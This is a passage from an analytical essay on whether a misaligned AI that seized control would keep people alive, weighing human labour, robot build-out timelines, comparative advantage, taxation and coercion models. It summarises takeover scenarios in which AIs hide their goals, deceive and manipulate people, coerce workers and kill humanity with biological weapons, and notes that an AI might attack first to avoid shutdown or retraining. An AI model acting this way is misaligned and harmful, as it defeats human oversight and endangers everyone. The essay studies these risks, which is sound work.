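The comparison applies to care that engineers try to build into an AI. A critic who commented on Soares's essay argued that slight care could also arise by accident, because the process that forms an AI's preferences is messy. The critic noted that people spend money on all sorts of things they hardly care about, and that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. Soares replied that he thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he would expect it to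 build an optimised imitation of humanity instead of keeping the original, and he doesn't count that as survival.

Other readers gave people worse odds than Greenblatt did. The reader who put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent allowed only about 1 per cent for preferences that an AI acquired in training. This reader expected training that went wrong to produce something more like crude simulated humans who praised the AI all day. Another reader thought a takeover would kill either relatively few people or almost everyone, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back and either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. That reader's figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people. The difference from Greenblatt's 50 per cent depends largely on whether an AI could ruin the planet without a war, and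 not on how useful people would be.

The reader who was so doubtful about slight care gave survival through trade with aliens a higher chance, 5 to 10 per cent. People would be useful to the AI in a sense, though not for anything they did. It might keep them because another power would give something in return for their survival, or as something to bargain with if it ever met another AI in space. Greenblatt includes both trade with aliens that the AI later encounters and acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. A person's value to the AI would be whatever the other party was willing to give. A cheap robot would not reduce that value, because the other party wants people.

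Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about such things, and only a small fraction of them would have to devote any resources to it. The sceptical reader replied that ordinary kindness would not be enough, because the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

Even then, the AI might not need to keep anyone alive. Soares accepts that an AI could plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Stored records need no food and can't escape. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving the Earth might use up to a billionth. An AI that kept people purely to sell them would have good reason to choose storage, unless its customers insisted on living people.

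## The view that an AI would need human labour for a time

An AI that stored every human brain as soon as it took control would have nobody to repair its power stations. Turbines wear out, transformers fail, and data centres need new chips from factories that rely on mines, chemical plants and lorries. People still do much of this work by hand. In a January 2026 post, Cotra points out that AI systems would have to be able to keep themselves running without people before wiping them out, or they would fail too.

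Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his research on neural networks, made the point more casually in May 2023, shortly after announcing that he was leaving Google. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he told a conference that AI "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", but maybe not after that. He didn't specify how long. He also said that an AI that couldn't pull levers itself could get people to pull them, and that people wouldn't realise something much cleverer was manipulating them.

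By the replacement test, this dependence makes human work extremely valuable, since an AI produces nothing without electricity. But the value belongs to the workforce as a whole, because an AI that could not survive losing all its technicians could still lose one with almost no effect. It would therefore have reason to keep enough people to do the work, plus some spares.

### What self-sufficiency requires

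Cotra has tried to define when this dependence would end. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if the AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants behind them, could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if all humans died tomorrow. At first the AIs might make room for more copies by improving their own code. Once those improvements ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build housing and power sources for the chips. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

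An AI that knew how to do all this would still need people until it was actually doing the work. Suppose an AI could run a power plant through robots, but people still did the job. If they all died, the grid might fail before the AI could build and deploy the robots. Cotra expects AI to be put to use soon after it becomes capable, because AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years.

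An AI could take over before it could do without human labour. Cotra thinks AI systems might plausibly keep firm control of the world while people did key physical tasks for them. The systems might also manipulate or coerce people into building whatever they lacked. After such a takeover, an indifferent AI would be in charge of workers it still needed.

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems running today. She would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track how that number shrinks. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would matter a great deal for takeover scenarios. Human labour may be easiest to seize shortly before it stops being useful, since an AI could hardly round up tens of millions of workers without anyone else noticing, but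 a few hundred would fit in one compound.

### Hands for an AI

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages by which an economy might get from very capable AI to machines that can do without people. They present the paper as a rough research note. AI would first direct human labourers. Robots would then replace the labourers in factories that build more robots, and finally very small machines would build almost anything that physics allows.

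The human stage comes first because it requires only that AI get better at thinking, and mental work is easier to automate than physical work. Records of how people do mental work are plentiful, while data from the physical world is expensive to collect. A company that has trained a powerful AI can also run millions of copies at once, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce by the million. For a while, then, physical labour would be scarce relative to thinking.

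At this stage, an AI would guide workers through phones or other sensors, much as Cotra and Lee imagine. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They allow a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers moving into manual jobs, which multiply to twelve, and they round this to ten. The factor for firms looks weakest, because the best firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and advice can't provide the machines. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by comparing average firms with good ones rather than the very best.

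Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economic consequences of advanced AI, described much the same arrangement on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In his version, the worker needs no training because the AI coaches every movement better than any human instructor could. He supposes that physical hand motions make up about 10 per cent of work now, so a rich country could increase its manual labour roughly tenfold by moving people out of other tasks. People in poor countries could become far more productive by acting as an AI's hands. Shulman compares this to updating the software on existing graphics chips, with humanity as a "legacy population" whose hands and feet are mostly idle. He admits that he left the time needed to build tools for everyone out of this estimate.

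The workers would then build the robots that replace them. The industrial robot industry makes only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, but the car industry makes over 60 million vehicles, and Shulman reckons that the same mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. (If a car weighs a tonne and a half, that allows 90 kilograms for each robot.) He cites as a precedent the Second World War, when American factories switched from civilian to military production over several years without superhuman AI managing them.

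Shulman applies the argument to chip factories in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Chip manufacturers struggle to expand quickly partly because they can't find or train enough skilled staff. The world has plenty of people who could do the physical work if AI provided the skill, and they could fill the gap until there were enough robots. He also considers a scenario he doesn't believe will happen, in which nobody can ever build a dexterous robot. In that case, every human worker would eventually be doing manual work for an AI, and AI's dependence on human labour would be permanent.

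These accounts do not describe slavery. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical labour might rise, though a larger supply of labourers makes this uncertain. They add that people might lose some freedom in exchange for the extra productivity. But the arrangement would work just as well for an AI with goals of its own.

### How quickly robots could take over

Directing people better is a one-off gain, because people can only work so efficiently. Growth after that depends on robots building robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

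One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, the value added by American manufacturing was about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that had gone into new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Abundant AI labour might make this two to four times faster, which suggests a doubling time of a year or less, allowing for the time it takes to build factories.

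The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's rate, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would soon need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so the estimate rises to one to two years. Removing the cost of human mental work lowers it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for initial doubling times. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

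Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also uses data on American industry and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This support is not quite independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the first of their methods.

Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If that takes three doublings and the first takes a year, the first three would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years, 100,000 robots would have become about 51 million, roughly the number of people who sustain AI systems now if Cotra's guess is right. This assumes that the robots can already do everything a human labourer can and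 that materials don't run short. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials will run short, because resource shortages have never capped economic growth.

Others expect it to go faster. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in less than a year robots could be producing more than human arms and legs do, and that their number might then double every few months. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

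An AI would probably not have to force anyone to start building a robot economy. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to build one, because whoever does so first will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. Governments and companies would pay people to build the machines, and the AI would then no longer need human labour.

### What becomes of the workers

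People do different jobs in different AI takeover scenarios. In Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, AI companies penalise bad behaviour whenever they detect it, which teaches their systems not to get caught. Companies then appear that own huge numbers of AI servers and robot-operated factories, and nobody is sure what the robots are for. The people nominally in charge are rumoured to be acting on bribes or threats and following instructions whose purpose they don't understand.

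Robots already do the physical work in those factories, so the AI seems to need its front men for their legal authority and their signatures. It pays some, threatens others and deceives nearly everyone else. Later it controls whole countries, either through such people or by taking over the military equipment. Karnofsky doesn't say when it stops needing the front men. By the end, people may have died out because they were a nuisance, or they may live under AI control with no way out. He doesn't mention anything the AI gets from the second outcome, though it sounds like people being kept captive to be used.

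*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes an AI that relies more on deception. Cotra cites it as an example of an AI secretly getting people to provide the infrastructure it needs. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, the AI hides its goals while governments let it build a robot economy. People lose their jobs, but the AI manages the change so smoothly that they don't much mind. By 2030 the AI no longer needs people and finds them in the way, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

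Even then, the AI in *AI 2027* has robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for later study or possible revival. Some years later, creatures bred from humans, which differ from people about as much as corgis differ from wolves, sit in imitation offices and approve of whatever the AI does, satisfying a drive left over from its training. The creatures illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's design argument, because an AI that wants approval can breed something that gives it more readily than a person would.

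An AI might try to avoid relying on human cooperation by building its robots in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers an underground industry, which would be safer from attack but couldn't use sunlight for power. To replace people, it would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, with enough autonomous robots and hidden data centres to survive retaliation. The essay acknowledges that this could be difficult to hide. The approach in *AI 2027* seems more plausible, since an AI doesn't need to hide factories that governments want it to build.

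### How long the need would last

In a 2026 conversation, Cotra told Lee that manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They agreed that the robots were not very useful yet, but disagreed about why. Cotra suspected that the main problem was control, in which case better AI could make existing bodies much more capable. Lee put more weight on the limits of the bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it. Robots can dance, because gross movement is largely a matter of physics, but handling objects is much harder for them.

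Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that AI systems have little to learn dexterity from, because engineers lack the sensors to record the signals behind it in humans. Others reply that a robot could make up for a poor sense of touch with other instruments, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

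Robots also have to last. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. He grants that an AI needing only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. That would be far harder with a large workforce. If every robot were beyond repair after a week, keeping ten million in service would take 520 million new ones a year.

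Lee is sceptical because he has written about machines that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1 per cent took much longer than people had hoped. He expects the same in factories, where a machine bolted to the floor may do nearly all of a job while a person brings it the parts.

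That last 1 per cent is spread around the world. If an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams. So an AI might need many people, in places too far apart for one compound.

Chip factories pose a different problem, because much of what their workers know has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently able AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. The essay on robotic infrastructure calls chip factories the main difficulty, but suggests that building all the infrastructure might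 take only around a year.

The published estimates look further apart than they are, because they start from different moments.

| Whose estimate | Starting point | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | AI can do skilled mental work and direct people | Robots outproduce human arms and legs | Less than a year |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Machines can do all physical labour | The number of robots doubles for the first time | About a year, or a few years |
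| Cotra | January 2026 | AI could survive without people | Perhaps within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | 2026 | AI could survive without people | Less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years; median of 50 |

Lee also sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from one robot with all the relevant human abilities to a hundred million or a billion affordable ones. His median for the whole process is 50 years, which implies a wait of roughly 30 or 40 years for the first such robot. The growth calculations start once that robot exists, so they are not evidence about how long the wait will be.

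For people under an AI's control, though, the date when it could manage without them matters less than the gap between when it could take over and that date. If both were 50 years away, the AI might need people for only a few months. Lee's remark that an AI could run a society through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace everyone is closer to an estimate of this gap. A long period of use is most plausible if AI soon becomes much better at thinking while robot hands improve slowly. But a superintelligence would also be working on the hands, so a gap of several decades is hard to believe unless physical experiments slow that work.

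An AI might skip the robot stage by designing molecular machines, as Yudkowsky expects. Cotra can imagine AI developing small, self-replicating, partly biological machines before ordinary robots are good enough, and she finds it hard to put the probability very low. Lee thinks a clever enough AI would probably find something of this kind, but that it might take decades. He says aircraft outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A hand that heals when cut might be just as far beyond what engineers can make with steel and plastic.

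Living things show that fast replication is possible. Davidson and Hadshar note that some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies in days, but nobody knows how to direct such organisms to build things like power stations. They make nanotechnology the last stage, though they allow that AI might develop it before any industrial explosion. They also think some technologies will have to wait until the physical infrastructure exists to run experiments, which counts against skipping the robot stage. Shulman prefers not to rely on Drexler's proposed chemistry because he considers it controversial.

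The shortcut would still require human labour at first. In Cotra's version, superintelligent systems in a data centre direct both people and robots in wet-lab research. But a research programme might need only enough people to staff a few laboratories, and an AI that took this route would have no use for almost everyone else's labour, even at the start.

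## The view that people would stay worth trading with or taxing

Even if machines could do every job better than people, human work might still be worth paying for, because an AI's computing power is limited and whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for another. This argument relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade.

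The economics writer Noah Smith is the best-known defender of this view. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) imagines some computing power that could provide $1,000 worth of medical advice in an hour, when a human doctor could provide only $200 worth. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor.

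The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants research results for its own purposes. Suppose it can produce either 100 units of research or 50 units of assembly work in an hour, while a person can do no research but can assemble 5 units. The AI would take six minutes to assemble those 5 units, and it could produce 10 units of research in that time. It therefore gains by hiring the person at any hourly wage worth less to it than those 10 units of research.

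But suppose the food, land and energy that support an hour of human work could instead run computers that would produce 15 units of research. The person still has the comparative advantage in assembly, but *v* is 10 and *a* is 15. An indifferent AI would lose 5 units for every hour it kept the person, so the person fails the replacement test.

Some of Smith's readers objected that computing will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replies that the richer AI makes the world, the more valuable AI's best uses become, and the more is lost by using it for anything else. In the example, an AI that could produce 1,000 units of research an hour, but was no better at assembly, would save 100 units of research by having the person do the assembly. But the computers that the person's upkeep could run would also have improved, and would now produce 150 units. In both versions of the example,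 the upkeep would run the AI for nine minutes, long enough to assemble 7.5 units, which is more than the person assembles in an hour. If an AI can turn a person's upkeep into more computing, the value of its research doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on whether the AI or the person assembles more with the same resources.

### Whether people and computers need the same things

The person in the example fails because people and computers compete for the same resources. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein look at when this would happen. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at maintaining its own servers, but steering repair robots would use computing power that it could spend on finding primes. It might therefore give people something it can produce with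 little effort, such as a vaccine formula, in return for looking after the server racks. Since there are infinitely many primes, the AI would always have a better use for its computing power than repairs.

A human employer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy. People don't need chips to live, so if chips are scarce, hiring people frees some chips for the AI's main goal, and the AI can pay them in things it has plenty of. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the AI needs, and it could do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein conclude that in this second case the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

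The figure of 15 units assumes that the AI can easily turn energy and land into working computers. If it had no spare chips, the same food and electricity might get it only 2 units of research, and the person would easily pass the test.

A commenter on *AI alignment through comparative advantage* argues that this shortage wouldn't last. A person who wanted to compute primes would need other people to grow food, because one person can do only a limited amount of work. The commenter points out that an AI has no fixed size and can build more computers if it wants more computing power.

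Smith thinks that would be hard. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. This is a good reason to expect chips to stay scarce for some time, but a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to work on the problem. Chip factories also still depend on skilled human staff, so a shortage is most plausible while an AI would need human labour anyway.

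When Smith reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had said only that well-paid work for everyone was possible, and that the real danger was data centres taking the land and energy people need. He wants laws to limit this, and expects most governments to act before people starve. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. After a takeover there would be no such governments or owners, so Smith's case is much stronger for an economy under human control than for one run by a misaligned AI.

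### Horses and sunlight

Yudkowsky criticised the argument from trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was replying to people who thought superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. By his figures, an AI that enclosed the sun would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight if it left a gap for the Earth. He compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but would not give away for nothing.

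People might hope to sell the AI something in return for the light. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the biscuit that much, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere, and the same ceiling applies to *v*.

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and one is better at making both. If they trade, the better one gets the same meals for 25 hours of work instead of 26, and the other for 45 hours instead of 50. But the calculation assumes that both populations will go on existing whether or not they trade. It leaves out whether the stronger country would gain more by taking the weaker one's land. Yudkowsky notes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

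His other example is horses, which are popular with critics of the trade argument. In *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked where comparative advantage fails for them. The post quotes an account saying that after engines, and tractors in particular, reduced the need for draught horses, owners sold many for slaughter and several breeds went into steep decline.

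Horses could still pull as well as before, and Smith notes that their food got cheaper over this period. But motor vehicles hurt horses in two ways. They did the horses' work, and they made city land for stables and the human time needed to look after horses scarcer, because both could now earn more in other uses.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with anyone. Their owners decided for them, whereas Ricardo's model is about parties who can refuse a deal and live on their own. The essay imagines a ruler of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine or cloth. He would still want each country to do whatever it was relatively best at, but the theory does not imply that he would share the gains. Similarly, the essay argues that if people could get more out of a patch of sunlight than a superintelligent AI could, the AI could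 probably force them to do so.

Comparative advantage can therefore give an AI a reason to keep people working without giving it a reason to pay them. Unlike horses, people can own property, learn new trades and organise, but these advantages would protect them only as long as the AI could not overrule them.

Trade might also keep only some people employed. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

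### Wages tied to the cost of computing

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what might happen to wages if computers could do all human work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy where AI can do any job with enough computing power, and where the supply of computing power keeps growing. He writes the amount of each kind of work as

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the computing power used for the same job, and *α* is how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. He allows *α* to be any finite number, however large, and treats physical work as needing energy as well as computation.

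Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them.

Even if AI is relatively best at research and people at repairing power lines, the economy would soon need computers to do repairs too. This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose theory suggests that each would stick to one job. If they did, the amount of research would keep growing while the amount of repair work stayed the same, and more research would soon be of little use without more power lines. Once computers also do repairs, an hour of human repair work is worth only the computing power it saves.

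Suppose it takes 1,000 units of computing power to do a repairer's work for a year, and each unit could otherwise add $50 to the economy's output. The repairer's wage is then $50,000. If the supply of computing power grows a thousandfold, output also grows about a thousandfold, but the wage stays at $50,000. Restrepo still thinks wages would on average be higher than before such AI existed. People in supplementary jobs would earn less than it would cost to replace them, so nobody would bother to replace them. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his view, most human work isn't important enough to automate.

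Labour's share of total income would fall towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match the brains of eight billion people. He also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, at which point human brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

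*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is more optimistic about manual work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, can take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics takes relatively little. The note shows that people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time if replacing them took enough computing power. They would keep those jobs permanently only if no amount of computing power could replace them or if the supply of it stopped growing. Restrepo's model already lets the computing power needed to replace people vary from job to job, so the disagreement is about whether there will eventually be enough of it.

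In Restrepo's model, a person's work can never be worth more than the computing power that would replace it, which makes the ceiling on *v* precise. But the model leaves out *a*, because the number of people is fixed in advance and feeding them uses none of the computers' resources. His workers therefore earn a living without the model addressing whether they would be worth keeping alive. An indifferent AI could accept every step of his argument and still find that people used more resources than they saved.

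### Contracts between people and AIs

A misaligned AI that was too weak to be sure of winning a fight might prefer trade to violence, because it could lose everything if an attempted takeover failed. Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI and the economy, expects such AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their work for property. He thinks people could benefit, because the AIs would produce valuable things to pay for what they wanted.

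Salib and Goldstein think current law makes a fight between AI and people more likely. An AI company owns its systems and can legally switch off or retrain any with the wrong goals, so such an AI has reason to attack first, and people have reason to stop it before it can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

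They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small deals, with each side gaining 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so neither would want to start a fight.

The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out discounting. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But in their example, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor *δ* is above 0.9994 per deal. If the two sides made one deal a day, the required discount factor would be about 0.8 a year, which a fairly patient AI might well meet. If they made only one a year, almost no AI would be patient enough. Peace would depend on how often they traded and how much they gained each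 time, as well as on how long they kept trading.

It would also depend on neither side knowing when trade would end. In a game with a known last round, an AI would have nothing to lose by attacking in that round. People would expect this and attack in the round before, and the same reasoning then undermines peace in every earlier round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. This is a serious difficulty if an AI can predict roughly when robots will replace its human workers.

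They also cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. These results come from groups with roughly similar abilities, and neither group was about to build a cheaper replacement for the other. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that contract rights would do little good once people had nothing left to sell.

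### Punishment, flight, taxes and credit

Courts can enforce contracts against an AI only if it is weak enough to punish. Thompson starts with such an AI, then supposes that it is stronger and people are in a worse position, to see what would still restrain it.

In his first case, the AI buys zinc only if people can credibly threaten to punish theft, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity or computing power. The threat is credible only if punishing a theft would cost people less than letting it go. If a theft would cost people 20 and punishing it would cost 10, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishing it would cost 30, the AI expects no punishment and steals the zinc.

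In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. People who lose everything to one AI can move at least part of their production to another's territory, so a patient AI would take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft" because the AIs compete by taking less from people. It works only if the rivals don't collude and at least one of them wants more people. If the AIs had all learned to manage without human labour, they would have no reason to compete for it.

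The third case has a single dominant AI and nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has a stake in how much its people produce. If the AI seizes everything now, people will have less reason or ability to produce in later years. If it takes a regular tax instead, they carry on producing. Call *S* the gain from seizing everything now, *T* the yearly tax, *s* the yearly take after a seizure, and *δ* the discount factor. Taxing people for ever is worth

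*T* / (1 − *δ*)

and seizing everything is worth

*S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

so the AI taxes people if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10. Seizing everything gets the AI 70 more than taxing would in the first year, but 20 less in every later year. The AI prefers to tax if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Such an AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. He concludes that the worst outcome would happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

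But Thompson assumes from the start that *T* is greater than *s*, so that people who keep working yield more each year than whatever is left after a seizure. That is plausible if the AI can only collect zinc from demoralised miners. It is much less plausible if the AI can put its own machines in the mine. With *S* and *T* unchanged, better machines would have this effect:

| Yearly take after a seizure (*s*) | Discount factor needed for the AI to tax people |
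|---|---|
| 10 | At least 0.78 |
| 20 | At least 0.88 |
| 29 | At least 0.99 |
| 40 | None is high enough |

In the last row, the AI gains 70 units by seizing everything in the first year and another 10 every year after that. A more patient AI then has more reason to seize everything, because it cares more about the extra 10 units a year. Thompson's result therefore depends on people being hard to replace, which the pessimists deny.

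His calculation also compares taxing people for ever with seizing everything at once. An AI could instead tax people while it built machines, then seize everything when the machines were ready. For years, taxpayers would see no difference between this and permanent taxation.

In the final case, Thompson assumes that the AI has no interest in the future and only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing barely enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. To get more, the AI would have to pay them in advance and wait for the goods. He takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

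Let *E* be the value of the goods to the AI, *I* what it would gain by ignoring people, and *β* its discount factor over the wait. The AI pays in advance when *βE* is at least *I*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, *β* must be at least 0.8. But *I* depends on what else the AI could be doing. If it could make 60 on its own in the same time, it wouldn't deal with people however patient it was. The strategy also works only if people can stop working, and an AI with guards might not let them.

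Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would be prepared to pay more if the harm were worse. That seems optimistic, since people would have to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't get more easily by itself.

### When people are no longer needed

If rulers spare people because they profit from people's work, people have reason to worry about any ruler that can profit without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to economies, governments and cultures. It argues that these have served human interests fairly well partly because voters and consumers have some deliberate control over them, but also in large part because they couldn't function without people.

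In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and roughly 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies grow, ship and sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work instead, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to supply what people want.

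This could happen without any AI planning it or seizing power, because a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI, whatever its managers thought. Workers and employers might also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to take over, which would make people less useful even before AI could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think that teaching each AI system to do what its makers want would not be enough to prevent this, because the pressure to replace people comes from competition.

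A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would also have little incentive to give its citizens a say. This is Thompson's inequality applied to a human government, with AI profits in place of the machines on seized land. Kulveit and colleagues note that even regimes that seized property and committed genocide relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state that could run on AI would not rely on people in this way.

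People have protections other than being useful. Families and laws protect small children and the very old, who produce little. People could also own shares in the AI economy or live on payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in this way, at least in the milder version of their scenario, while a growing part of the economy served purposes unrelated to them. But those with most of the money would have more influence over the laws on property and benefits, and people could no longer defend those laws by going on strike.

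In the harsher version, most people can't afford food and housing, even though the economy looks wealthy. AI systems get more out of land, energy and raw materials than people do, so they can pay more for them, which pushes up prices. People would then fail something very like the replacement test, even though no AI had decided to get rid of them.

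## Whether forced labour would pay

An AI that had taken over but still needed human labour could pay people, force them, or build machines to replace them. Economists have studied the human version of this choice. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) points out that for most of history employers got most of their labour by force or the threat of it. It cites an International Labour Organization estimate, published in 2009, that more than 12.3 million people were still in forced labour. Many employers have evidently found forced labour profitable, so the question is under what conditions it is.

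### Scarce workers and free land

The economist Evsey Domar proposed an answer in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970), first written as a working paper (Domar, 1969). He started with Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The state needed a large army and could not pay for it from taxes, so it gave its soldiers land and expected peasants to work it for them. But Russia had conquered better soil along the Volga, and peasants left for it in large numbers. Landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed.

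Domar's model explains why these landowners wanted serfs. If good land is free, nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could make on their own farm, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left for himself. Giving the landowners all the land doesn't help them much while labour is scarce, because they bid up wages to attract workers. They can live off their estates only once the government takes away the peasants' right to move, which lets each owner keep whatever his peasants produce beyond what they need to survive. In the strict version of the model, any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but not all three.

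Scarce labour gives landowners a motive for force, but they also need a government willing to impose it. Domar admitted that his model couldn't predict what a government would do. The Black Death made labour scarce in England, but serfdom did not return. He suspected that the landowners who had lost the most peasants wanted the survivors to be free to move, so landowners never united. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes a more serious objection from economic historians, who argue that scarcity weakened serfdom because peasants could move to vacant holdings.

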